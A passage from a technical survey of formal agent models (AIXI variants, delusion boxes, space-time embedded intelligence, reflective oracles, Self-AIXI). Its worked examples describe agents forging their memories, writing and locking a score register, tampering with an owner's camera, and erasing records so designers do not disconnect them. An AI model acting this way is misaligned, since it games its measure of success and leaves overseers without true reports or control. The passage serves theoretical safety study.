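An agent that allows for altered memories does not know what it has done or even how many steps have passed. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do after its next memory arrives. Its future self will not know what came before that memory, so it will have to consider every earlier state that could have led to it. Which states could have done so depends on what the agent would have done in them, which depends on what it would have expected to happen next. The reasoning never reaches a fixed starting point. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past.

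Orseau and Ring propose to break the regress by assigning a probability to each memory state directly. They begin with a passive agent that only watches. The probability of finding itself with memory $m$ at some unknown time is

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) := \sum_q w_q \, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q \text{ outputs } m \text{ at } t} \gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $\gamma_t$ is a weight that is larger for early steps, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of $\gamma_t$ over all steps. An environment therefore gains probability if it produces $m$ often or early. The agent can use the formula without knowing the time.

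Orseau and Ring's formula can be applied to the well-known Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper on one day if it lands heads and on two days if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Philosophers disagree about whether her probability for heads when she wakes should be 1/3 or 1/2. If both days have equal weight, the formula gives 1/3, because the tails world produces her waking memory twice. If the second day counts half as much as the first, it gives 0.4. Orseau and Ring also mention counting only the first time an environment produces a memory, which would give 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues report that either 1/3 or 1/2 can lead to good decisions when combined with a suitable decision theory.

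For an agent that acts, Orseau and Ring average over every sequence of actions it might have taken, with equal weight for all sequences of the same length. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its memory is a string of 20 ones. A "copycat" world, which writes down the agent's actions, produces this string after only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 actions. A world that always writes ones produces the same string after every sequence. If the two worlds have equal prior weight, the agent will consider the always-ones world about a million times more probable.

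This removes the regress, but only by ignoring what the agent knows about itself. If its policy is to choose 1 every time, a copycat world would certainly have produced the string, and the evidence favours neither world. Orseau and Ring are tentative about the proposal and suggest there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

### A false belief of the agent's own making

Orseau and Ring do not include a delusion box in their memory model. The argument that follows combines the two models and appears in neither paper.

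An agent that uses the box knows where its observations come from if its history is protected. Suppose instead that a cleaning robot can edit its memory. The floor is dirty, and the robot assigns this a probability of 0.7. It sets the box to show a clean floor and, in the same step, replaces the box program in its record with the identity function. Its memory now contains a picture of a clean floor that appears unaltered. If the robot trusts its memory, it becomes certain that the floor is clean, a false belief that it caused itself.

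If the robot's policy is deterministic, it can still detect its own forgery with the check in Theorem 1. It recomputes what it would have done at that step and finds that it would have switched on the box and erased the evidence. To pass the check, it would also have to forge earlier entries so that its policy, given those entries, would have left the box alone.

A random policy makes the deception easier. Let $f$ be the probability that the robot forges its record in this situation. A robot that knows $f$ and remembers a clean floor should believe that the floor is dirty with probability

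$$\frac{0.7f}{0.7f + 0.3}$$

An agent that understands its own habits can deceive itself only if it rarely forges its records. If it always forges a clean record when the floor is dirty, then reading a clean record leaves its probability that the floor is dirty at 0.7, so it learns nothing and is not deceived. If it forges only a tenth of the time, that probability falls to about 0.19, and it is badly misled whenever the record is forged.

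Whether an agent would gain from a forged memory depends on what its utility function evaluates. In Orseau and Ring's definition of the best policy for an agent with an alterable memory, that function takes the memory state as its input, so a forged memory counts as much as a true one. This rule affects the four agents differently.

The reward-seeking agent already gets a reward of 1 from the box and cannot get more by forgetting that the box is the source. Forgetting may reduce its reward, because an agent that falsely remembers earning 1 without the box may switch the box off and go back to earning 0.2. Erasing the record would help the agent if its designers read its memory and disconnected any agent that had used the box. If it had no box, it could write a reward of 1 directly into its memory, which would serve the same purpose as the box.

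The goal-seeking agent is scored only on its observations, so it gains nothing directly by hiding the box program. It can gain by forgetting its success, because the rule that it can succeed only once depends on a memory that can't be erased. In the example of the three indicator lights, one success through the box takes three steps and is worth 0.125. If the agent then erases its memory of the lights but remembers the box, it can reach its goal again at steps six, nine and so on, for a total of 1/7, or about 0.143.

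**The prediction-seeking agent** predicts perfectly while it knows what the box will show, so forgetting can only cause errors. But under this scoring rule it can be wrong about everything without losing utility. In the world of Statement 1, it remembers only 0s and predicts another 0, but then has a memory containing only 1s. It would have predicted the latest 1 from the earlier 1s in that memory, so it scores a success.

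**The knowledge-seeking agent** has the most to gain from altering its memory. In the basic model it avoids the box because its record includes the box program, so every world with a box remains possible whatever the box shows. If it replaces that program in its record with the identity function, the same observations appear to rule those worlds out. In the earlier example of four equally likely worlds, an honest record of a constant box program leaves $\rho(h)$ at 0.5 or more, while a forged record that fits none of the four brings it to 0, the best possible score. Under AIXI's prior, some program fits any finite record, so $\rho(h)$ cannot reach 0, but the agent could make it extremely small by filling its memory with a long, irregular string. Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked therefore holds only for an agent that remembers what it has introduced.

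Statement 3 does not prevent this. It protects the agent from a world that cannot predict its actions, but the agent can work out its own choices. The agent could compose a false history in which every action is one it would have taken, and pass it to the world to write into the agent's memory.

The incentive for self-delusion disappears if the agent uses its current record to score what it expects will actually happen. A knowledge-seeking agent would then count only what it had truly observed, including the box program, and a forged memory would make its later exploration worse. The goal-seeking agent would count only its first success. Any of the four agents might still erase a record to hide it from others, but none would value the false belief for its own sake.

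## When the world computes the agent: space-time embedded intelligence

In the memory model, an outside machine still runs the agent's program, instantly and without error. Orseau and Ring removed that machine in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, so the world itself computes the agent. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the resulting problem is to find the initial setting of bits, in a block of memory on some computer in a realistic world, that gives the best expected future. The problem grew out of two earlier ways of measuring how good an agent is.

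### Legg's measure and bounded optimality

AIXI's equations describe how one agent chooses its actions. The AI researcher Shane Legg turned them into a grade for any agent. He treated an agent as a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action after each history, and defined its intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := V(\pi,\lambda), \qquad V(\pi,h) := \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) \sum_o \xi(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,r(o) + V(\pi,hao)\,\big]$$

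Here $\lambda$ is the empty history and $r(o)$ is the reward in observation $o$. The mixture $\xi$ covers all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, with more weight on simpler ones. The formula contains no maximum over actions because the policy already fixes how the agent acts. AIXI gets the highest grade because the grade ignores computing time.

Bounded optimality takes the machine into account. As Russell and Subramanian (1995) define it in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the best agent for a machine $M$ runs the program with the highest value among the programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ that $M$ can run:

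$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each. On a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, only finitely many programs fit, and at least one of them has the best expected result under tournament conditions, even if nobody can identify it. Speed matters as much as quality. Three of their sample procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is at 6 seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure alone.

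Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside both the agent and its environment. The function defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent need not represent that function. They judge an agent by what it does, whether or not it thinks.

Orseau and Ring combine the two definitions and let the program rewrite itself. At each step, the program has $\tilde t$ units of computing time and $\tilde l$ bits of memory in which to produce an action and its own successor:

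$$V(\pi_t,h) := \sum_{\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle} \pi_t(\langle a_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t} \rho(o_t \mid h a_t)\big[\gamma_t\, u(h a_t o_t) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h a_t o_t)\big]$$

The weights $\gamma_t$ serve as the horizon function and add up to 1. The program receives only the latest observation, so it can retain information only by writing it into its successor. The optimal agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value. Nobody can compute which program that is, but the program itself, unlike AIXI, runs within its limits on an ordinary machine.

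### Putting the program and memory in the world

In the combined definition, the agent passes its next program directly to itself. A space-embedded agent instead proposes that program to the world. An outside machine of unlimited speed then runs whatever program the world returns, as in the model of mortal agents. The world can now rewrite the agent's memory along with its code.

The ordinary actions and observations turn out to be redundant. A robot's camera can write its image straight into the memory that holds the robot's program, and its motors can read their commands from the same memory. Orseau and Ring therefore drop the exchange of actions and observations and keep only the contents of this shared storage. If $h$ is the record of all proposed and actual contents, ending with the present program $\pi_t$, its value is

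$$V(h) := \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid h\pi'_t)\big[\gamma_t\, u(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1}) + V(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})\big] \qquad (5)$$

At each step, the program writes $\pi'_t$ into the storage, and the world then turns it into $\pi_{t+1}$. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict changes to itself, such as its owners giving it new sensors or more efficient code.

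When the world contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any such agent, Orseau and Ring describe a world that gives it a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1 at every step. A world that receives only the agent's actions could not do this, because it cannot distinguish two programs until their actions differ.

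The result shows how unfair a world can be, but it is little evidence of how intelligent the agents are. A copy of the unlucky program with one unused bit changed would get the full reward. (The world would have to remember which program it started with, or the agent could escape by changing that bit itself.) An agent that is best on average still exists, since $\rho$ may give such worlds very little weight. However, the result removes a guarantee of the basic model, in which some exploring agents were certain to approach the best achievable reward and so would end up using a delusion box. No agent can have that guarantee in every world that reads its code.

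### Letting the world run the program

Equation (5) still depends on the outside machine in one place. The factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is the probability that the program writes $\pi'_t$ when the machine runs it. Orseau and Ring replace it with the probability that the world's own workings produce $\pi'_t$. Both sums then describe things that the world does, so they merge into one, and the space-time-embedded agent has the value

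$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big] \qquad (6)$$

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1) \qquad (7)$$

where $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. The basic agent of line (3) takes a maximum at every future step. In equation (6) each future step is only an average over what the world might do next, and the single maximum, in (7), is over initial programs. After that, $\rho$ generates every later state $\pi_t$, including whatever the agent computes.

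The world determines how much computing gets done, so the time limit $\tilde t$ is no longer needed. The length limit $\tilde l$ remains because without it the best initial program might be infinitely long. In practice, $\tilde l$ is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. It applies only to the initial program $\pi_1$, so the agent may grow afterwards, and its actions may also improve the computer it runs on.

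*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game that shows why the outside machine matters. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. It can take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking the box requires a great deal of computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Legg's measure cannot represent this game, because its environments respond to actions but not to the computation used to choose them. In equation (6), heat is part of the world's state. A program that takes one prize scores 1, and a program that calculates at full speed scores 0. A program that calculates slowly, with pauses to cool down, scores 10 if the hardware allows it.

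Orseau and Ring offer two ways to picture the model. In one, the world is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent is the content of one tape, which the machine uses like any other. In the other, the world is a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of $\sqrt{\tilde l} \times \sqrt{\tilde l}$ cells, surrounded by cells whose state the designers do not control.

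The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose the square measures 101 by 101 cells, which takes 10,201 bits, and the heart is at the centre. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so nothing from outside can reach the centre cell during the first 50 steps. After that, the agent has to detect and avoid gliders, using only cells of the same grid to sense, compute and defend itself.

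Ring and Orseau's survival agent had to keep its whole program intact. Here only the heart has to survive, so the rest of the square may change completely, and the heart may drift away from where it started. The boundary between agent and world can soon disappear, so Orseau and Ring suggest treating $\pi_t$ at later steps as the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. That part may be the entire grid, even though $\pi_1$ covers only the initial square. For example, a designer could ask for as many live cells as possible anywhere in the world.

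### Where the delusion box has gone

The delusion box altered observations between the inner environment and the agent. Equation (6) contains no observations and no channel to carry them, so the box has no special place in it. Orseau and Ring prove nothing about self-delusion in this model. The derivation below applies their definition to a small invented world.

A robot has ten equally weighted steps. At each step, its arm can sweep the floor once, write a 1 into a score register, or lock the register so that it keeps its contents. The floor starts dirty, becomes clean after four sweeps, and stays clean. A sensor sets the register to 1 if the floor is clean and to 0 if it is dirty, unless the register is locked or the arm has just written to it. From step 5 on, an inspector prevents the arm from writing to an unlocked register. The table shows how many steps end with a 1 in the register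 and how many end with a clean floor.

| Initial program | Steps with a 1 in the register | Steps with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep throughout | 7 | 7 |
| Write a 1 whenever possible | 4 | 0 |
| Write a 1, lock the register, stop | 10 | 0 |
| Write a 1, lock the register, sweep | 10 | 5 |

If $u$ depends only on the register, the best initial programs set the register to 1 and keep it there. If $u$ depends on the floor, the best program starts sweeping immediately, because any step spent on the register delays the cleaning. Writing to the register serves the same purpose as the delusion box, but it is now an ordinary action on part of the world.

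The register-reading utility function gives the last two programs the same value, but doubt about the lock breaks the tie. Suppose there is an even chance that the inspector has a key and opens the register at step 5. Locking and stopping then averages 7, the same as honest sweeping. Locking and then sweeping averages 9.5, because the floor is clean from step 6 and the sensor restores the 1 after only one step at 0. The best program therefore cleans the floor in case the register is opened, but it still tampers with the register first.

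The length limit could prevent the tampering by accident. If the instructions for sweeping fit into $\tilde l$ bits and the instructions for writing and locking did not, the best program would sweep. This protection is weak because the limit applies only to the initial program, and a short program that copied the missing instructions from elsewhere might still fit.

In Ring and Orseau's special case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves like a survival agent because it has to keep operating the box. Once the robot with a reliable lock has secured the register, however, somebody could erase its program without lowering the score, because only the 1 in the register has to survive, much like the heart in the Game of Life.

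### An evaluator outside the world

The third program in the table consists of two instructions and a halt. It has no prior, predictions or beliefs about the floor, so it cannot be deluded in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't contain $u$ or the weights $\gamma_t$. Orseau and Ring note that these functions determine which program is best but need not appear inside it. In a harder world, the best program might need beliefs. If the lock could be behind either of two doors, for example, the robot might have to look. Its program would then contain a model of the world because the model raised its score, even though the definition doesn't require one.

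The selected program also makes no choices, at least on Orseau and Ring's account. They attribute genuine choice only to the processes that fix $\pi_1$ before the interaction begins, such as its programmers. They add that programmers are part of the world too, so the agent ultimately results from the world's initial conditions.

An experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, which Soares cites, shows how a selection process can exploit a score even when what it selects does no such reasoning. They used a genetic search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It passed a test of its output, much as the locking program passes a test of the register.

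The robot can overwrite the register, but it cannot change the rule that a 1 in the register counts as success, because that rule belongs to $u$, which no part of the world can reach. The model therefore puts the program, the memory and the computation inside the world but leaves the evaluation outside. A Cartesian boundary remains, now between the world and whoever evaluates it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects to this, describing the definition as relying on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. Embedded agents cannot step outside the universe in this way.

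Real designers are also part of the world, which weakens the good result for the floor-reading utility function. If the robot's owner checks the floor through a camera, her approval depends on the camera's image. A utility function that describes her approval therefore depends on a kind of register, and the best program may be one that tampers with the camera. For $u$ to depend on the floor itself, it would have to identify a floor in the raw state of the world, which is the aim of work on model-based utility functions.

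### Knowledge scored from outside and from a register

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box in the basic model, and it loses this immunity once it can forge its own record. Whether it remains an exception under space-time embedding depends on where the score comes from. This also follows from the definitions and is not a result of Orseau and Ring.

Suppose that a room is red in one world and blue in another, with equal weight. A robot can open the door and record the colour in its memory block. Its score is $-\rho$, as in the basic model, taken over the states that follow the initial program. (If the initial program counted too, the designers could raise the score simply by choosing an improbable program.)

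| How the evaluator gets the score | Open the door and record the colour | Record "green" without looking | Write the top score into a register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies a fixed $\rho$ to the actual states of the block | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Applies a fixed $\rho$ to the record in the block | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Reads a register that a routine fills in from the record | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The exception still holds in the top row. A robot that writes "green" without looking does so in both worlds, so the change in its memory rules out neither. The evaluator's history consists of what really happened to the block, including the forgery, and nothing inside the world can edit it.

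The middle row has the same problem as the memory model. The evaluator treats the record as accurate, and a green room is consistent with neither world, so $\rho$ falls to 0. In the bottom row, the robot does not need a false history. A knowledge score stored in a register works the same way as a reward, so the robot can write the highest score into the register and lock it, just as the reward-seeking robot does.

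The exception in the top row has two qualifications. First, random bits from a noise source would still raise the score, as they do in the basic model, unless the evaluator measures information gain instead. Second, the size of the window matters. If the window covers the whole world and not just the memory block, the state already includes the room's colour. Every program then scores −0.5, including one that does nothing, because the evaluator has learned the colour even though the robot knows no more than before.

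A prediction goal fails in a simpler way. If an outside evaluator rewards correct predictions of the block's next state, the best program may be one that keeps the block from ever changing, and by that measure Orseau's stone would get a perfect score.

### Self-reference

Any calculation by an embedded agent changes the world a little, so an agent that calculates the effects of its actions must also account for the effects of the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring claim to avoid this problem with a definition that computes the value of each initial program in its world and selects the best one. That program may reason about itself to whatever extent is optimal, including not at all.

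*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that uses a similar model to choose its own next version. Unlike AIXI, this agent treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world, and it has to establish that they will behave well.

Their agent has a safe default action and a clever but untrusted component, the suggester. The suggester may propose another action, including a rewrite of the agent, if it also supplies a proof that the expected utility is at least as high as that of the default. The agent checks the proof in a formal theory $T$. To approve a successor that works in the same way with a theory $T'$, the agent relies on the principle that whatever the successor proves is true:

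$$\Box_{T'}\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

where $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ means that $T'$ proves the statement $\varphi$. The natural choice is to let both versions use the same theory. But a theory that asserts this principle about itself for every statement also asserts its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it must then be inconsistent. It can prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is safe.

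Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but does not care when. The agent reasons that it can safely wait, because its identical successor will either press the button or find an argument that someone will press it later. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot trust its successor in this way, so it presses the button at once. For the same reason, it cannot approve even obviously safe rewrites, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

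One partial solution gives each successor a weaker theory, so an agent starting with the seventh theory in a series can justify only seven rewrites. Another uses an infinite series in which each theory can prove the next one sound, but only for a restricted class of statements. These include claims that a computer can check up to any given time, such as that the AI has not yet destroyed the world. This allows unlimited rewrites for suitable utility functions. Fallenstein and Soares still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. They admit that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about a physical environment, but note that a system based on probabilities ran into almost the same paradox.

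The button example also shows how far Orseau and Ring's claim holds. A program that always waits leaves the button up and scores 0, while a program that presses it scores 1, so Equation (7) selects the second program without proving anything about successors. The definition avoids the problem, but only because its evaluator is outside the world. Programmers looking for the best program have to reason about its successors from inside the world, and so does any program that rewrites itself by proof.

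### Too few assumptions?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. They prefer less drastic changes to AIXI, such as reflective AIXI, which can include its own actions in what it predicts. Soares makes the related complaint that the definition needs a distribution $\rho$ that already expresses our beliefs about the world, so it does little to explain how an embedded agent could form such beliefs.

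Orseau and Ring concede much of this. They say we greatly lack insight into $\rho$, which represents the universe we live in. They also accept that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, because it hides the loop of actions and observations that makes an agent's behaviour easy to analyse. Orseau told people who found the framework too difficult that they should blame the real world. He and Ring had not set out to make theorems simple to prove.

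The example of the robot and its register gives some support to both sides. The model gives a definite answer to a question about self-delusion without assuming that the robot has observations or beliefs. But nearly all of that answer comes from the invented details of the lock and the inspector, since Equation (6) supplies only the rule for comparing initial programs by their results.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) get more specific results by assuming a world that can run any algorithm and in which every small region follows the same local rules, as in the Game of Life. They prove that an agent inside such a world regains an ordinary boundary if its input cells are exactly the cells that determine what happens to its internal state over some number of steps. The rest of the world then acts like a standard environment that the agent can only partly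 observe. Only some embedded agents are therefore separated from their environment in this way. A glider that hit the agent's internal cells without passing through its inputs would violate the condition.

Lewandowski and colleagues also study an agent that writes the inputs it later reads, which gives it as much control over its experience as a delusion box would. Its objective, which they call interactivity, measures how much continued learning reduces its prediction errors compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An endless string of zeros scores nothing because both agents would predict it perfectly, and neither does pure noise, because learning does not help predict it. To score well, the agent has to keep giving itself experiences that are new but learnable. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks did better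 as their capacity grew.

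## Choosing and learning without a boundary: the embedded-agency critique and self-modelling agents

Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the delusion box. They assume that the agent can compare the value of using the box with the value of leaving it alone, and that it can become confident the box exists. An agent inside the world may have neither ability. Since 2015, researchers have designed several variants of AIXI that recover one or both.

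### Four features of embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. They list four features of agents like Emmy. The right-hand column below shows how each feature applies to the delusion box, a connection they do not make.

| Feature of an embedded agent | Consequence for the delusion-box argument |
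|---|---|
| It has no well-defined input and output channels | There is no fixed place for the box |
| It is smaller than its environment | It cannot store a complete model of a world with a box |
| It can reason about itself and improve itself | It may know what it is going to do, and then has trouble evaluating the alternative |
| It consists of the same kind of parts as its environment | Its program, memory and score can change, and its parts can work against each other |

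The four features overlap. For example, if the environment is much larger than the agent, it may contain copies of the agent, and then it is unclear which outputs belong to the agent and which to the copies.

The last feature also covers dangers that an agent creates for itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent whose goal is to save the world and which builds a sub-agent to make money. The sub-agent then pursues money at the world's expense. Similarly, a knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to use a delusion box, but if it built a subsystem and scored it on accurate predictions, that subsystem would have a reason to use one.

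### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It has the source code of the whole situation, including its own code. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

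Demski and Garrabrant show that this agent always takes the five if it searches for long enough. Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it, take the five and get 5, so the first half of $P$ would be true. The second half would be true as well, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not have taken the ten. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof:

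$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

where $\Box P$ means that $P$ is provable. In words, if a theory can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, it can prove $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the five. More thought would not help it, because every step is valid.

The same thing can happen with a delusion box. Suppose using the box pays 1 and working pays 0.5, and a robot works if it can prove that working pays more, and otherwise uses the box. By the same argument, it can prove that "if I work I get 0.5, and if I use the box I get 0", so it works. But its choice depends on which action its programmers made the default, not on what the box pays. If they had made working the default, the robot would use the box, even if the box paid only 0.5 and working paid 0.9.

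An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will not use the box, then

$$P(\text{reward } 1 \mid \text{use}) = \frac{P(\text{reward } 1 \text{ and use})}{P(\text{use})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The value of using the box is then undefined, so the agent cannot compare it with anything.

Ring and Orseau's agent avoids both problems because its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as inputs. It can determine what each program would output for either action, and it has no beliefs about which action it will choose.

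### When the true world is missing from the hypotheses

The original threshold for using the box, $P(DB) > 1/(2-\bar r)$, matters only if $P(DB)$ can exceed it. Bayesian learning reliably identifies the right predictions, at least for the actions the agent takes, when the prior gives the true world some weight. Emmy lacks this guarantee because she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about her world.

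For example, suppose a robot considers only two possibilities: it has a box that works on 80% of attempts, or it has no box and a reward of 1 follows 20% of attempts by chance. In fact it has a box that works half the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of a box by four, and each failure divides them by four. Starting from even odds, four more successes than failures make the odds 256 to 1 for a box, and four more failures than successes make them 256 to 1 against. Since successes and failures are equally likely, the odds keep wandering between such extremes however long the robot tests. If it stops using the box once the odds are low enough, an unlucky run can make it stop permanently.

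AIXI would not be caught this way, because its hypotheses include a box that works half the time. The usual proof that its predictions will turn out well stops applying only if the world contains something that none of its programs can compute, such as a guard who is another AIXI and decides when the box works. Even then, its predictions might still turn out well.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why adding the guard to the hypotheses does not solve the problem. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, so an agent with AIXI among its hypotheses would be more powerful than AIXI and would itself be missing from those hypotheses. In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that avoids this.

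Small classes of strategies can avoid this problem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect at every step. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step, or until betrayed, and then defect forever. The best response to that belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs can be right. But if they also allow for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class.

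### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imagined device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each query is about whether a program $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of outputting 1 is greater than $p$, and no if the probability of outputting 0 is greater than $1-p$. Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose between them at random.

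This freedom lets the oracle avoid the liar paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or a definite no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle may answer randomly only in that case.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used them the same year to build reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's overall prediction, an average over these hypotheses, is itself one of them, and that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for any of these environments.

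The agent chooses by turning its decision into a query. To decide whether to use a delusion box, it would construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\text{use}) - V(\text{leave}) + 1}{2}$$

and ask whether this is above ½. If using the box is worth 0.8 and leaving it is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.65, so the answer is yes and the agent uses the box. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may choose at random. Since the agent's policy is a program with access to the oracle, other agents' hypotheses can include it. A world with several reflective AIXIs in it is therefore among the hypotheses of each one.

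The oracle also takes the missing probability that Martin, Everitt and Hutter treated as the agent's chance of dying and redistributes it among the possible observations, so under every hypothesis another observation always follows. Reflective AIXI can still expect a future with no reward, but it cannot expect its observations to end.

Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds a series of partial oracles, each covering one more query than the last and giving more precise answers. When it cannot extend a partial oracle consistently, it goes back and tries another. It backtracks only finitely often at each level, so every answer eventually settles. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a procedure can therefore approximate reflective AIXI ever more closely, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI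 itself.

### A world that can predict the agent

In the basic model, a computable inspector could not, in general, predict what an uncomputable agent would do. A reflective oracle removes this limitation. The following example applies the oracle's definition to the delusion box.

At each step, an inspector asks the oracle whether the agent is more likely than not to use its box, and disconnects the box if the answer is yes. Using a connected box gives a reward of 1, using a disconnected one gives 0, and working gives 0.8. The agent knows all this, and its choice affects only the reward at the current step.

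If the agent were more likely than not to use the box, the inspector would disconnect it and the agent would do better to work. If the agent were less likely than not to use it, the inspector would leave it connected and the agent would do better to use it. The only consistent outcome is that the agent uses the box with probability 0.5. The agent will choose at random only if both actions are worth the same, so the inspector must disconnect the box with probability 0.2, which makes using it worth 0.8, the same as working.

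The agent still has a delusion box but no longer gains anything from it. Ring and Orseau's lower bound, which values trying to use a box at no less than $P(DB)$, assumes that any box that exists will work. They ensure this by hiding the box program from the inner environment, but an inspector who can predict the agent doesn't need to read the program.

### What reflective AIXI learns about the box

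Realizability alone does not make an agent confident that it has a box. Like ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the value of the policy it follows, so it may never learn what would happen if it used a box it hasn't tried.

Leike and colleagues use matching pennies to illustrate the problem. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by adapting to the other. But Leike and colleagues show that both could be reflective Bayesian agents with the kind of prior that can keep ordinary AIXI away from a delusion box, so neither ever deviates, even though each has the other among its hypotheses. Such a prior could also keep reflective AIXI away from a box.

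Thompson sampling gives a stronger result. An agent that uses it with reflective hypotheses will come within any chosen margin of the best reward available in its situation, with a probability that approaches 1 over time. This holds even if the world contains other agents as powerful as the agent itself. As in the basic model, such an agent ends up relying on a dependable box unless honest work yields almost as much reward. The theorem doesn't imply this in the inspector's world, because using the box there yields no more reward than working.

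Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the theory and question its assumption that all the agents use the same reflective oracle. They find it hard to see what would justify this for independent agents in the real world. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment, since it can use one oracle for both.

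### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by working out the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its future actions instead. It has a mixture of possible environments, $\xi$, and a separate mixture of policies that it might be following, $\zeta$. It learns about its environment from its observations and about its policy from its own past actions. At each step, it takes the action that would be best if it behaved afterwards as $\zeta$ predicts:

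$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$$

As the agent keeps improving on its predicted behaviour, $\zeta$ can learn to predict the improvements. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

A further example shows how this could affect a delusion box. A robot has ten steps left and gets a reward of 0.5 per step for working. Opening the box's lid takes one step and gives no reward, but using the box then gives 1 per step. A robot that plans ahead opens the lid, because that gives a total reward of 9, compared with 5 for working.

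Self-AIXI has to predict what it would do with an open box. Suppose it assigns a probability $s$ to using the box for all nine remaining steps, and otherwise expects to go back to work. Opening the lid is then worth

$$9s + 4.5(1-s) = 4.5 + 4.5s$$

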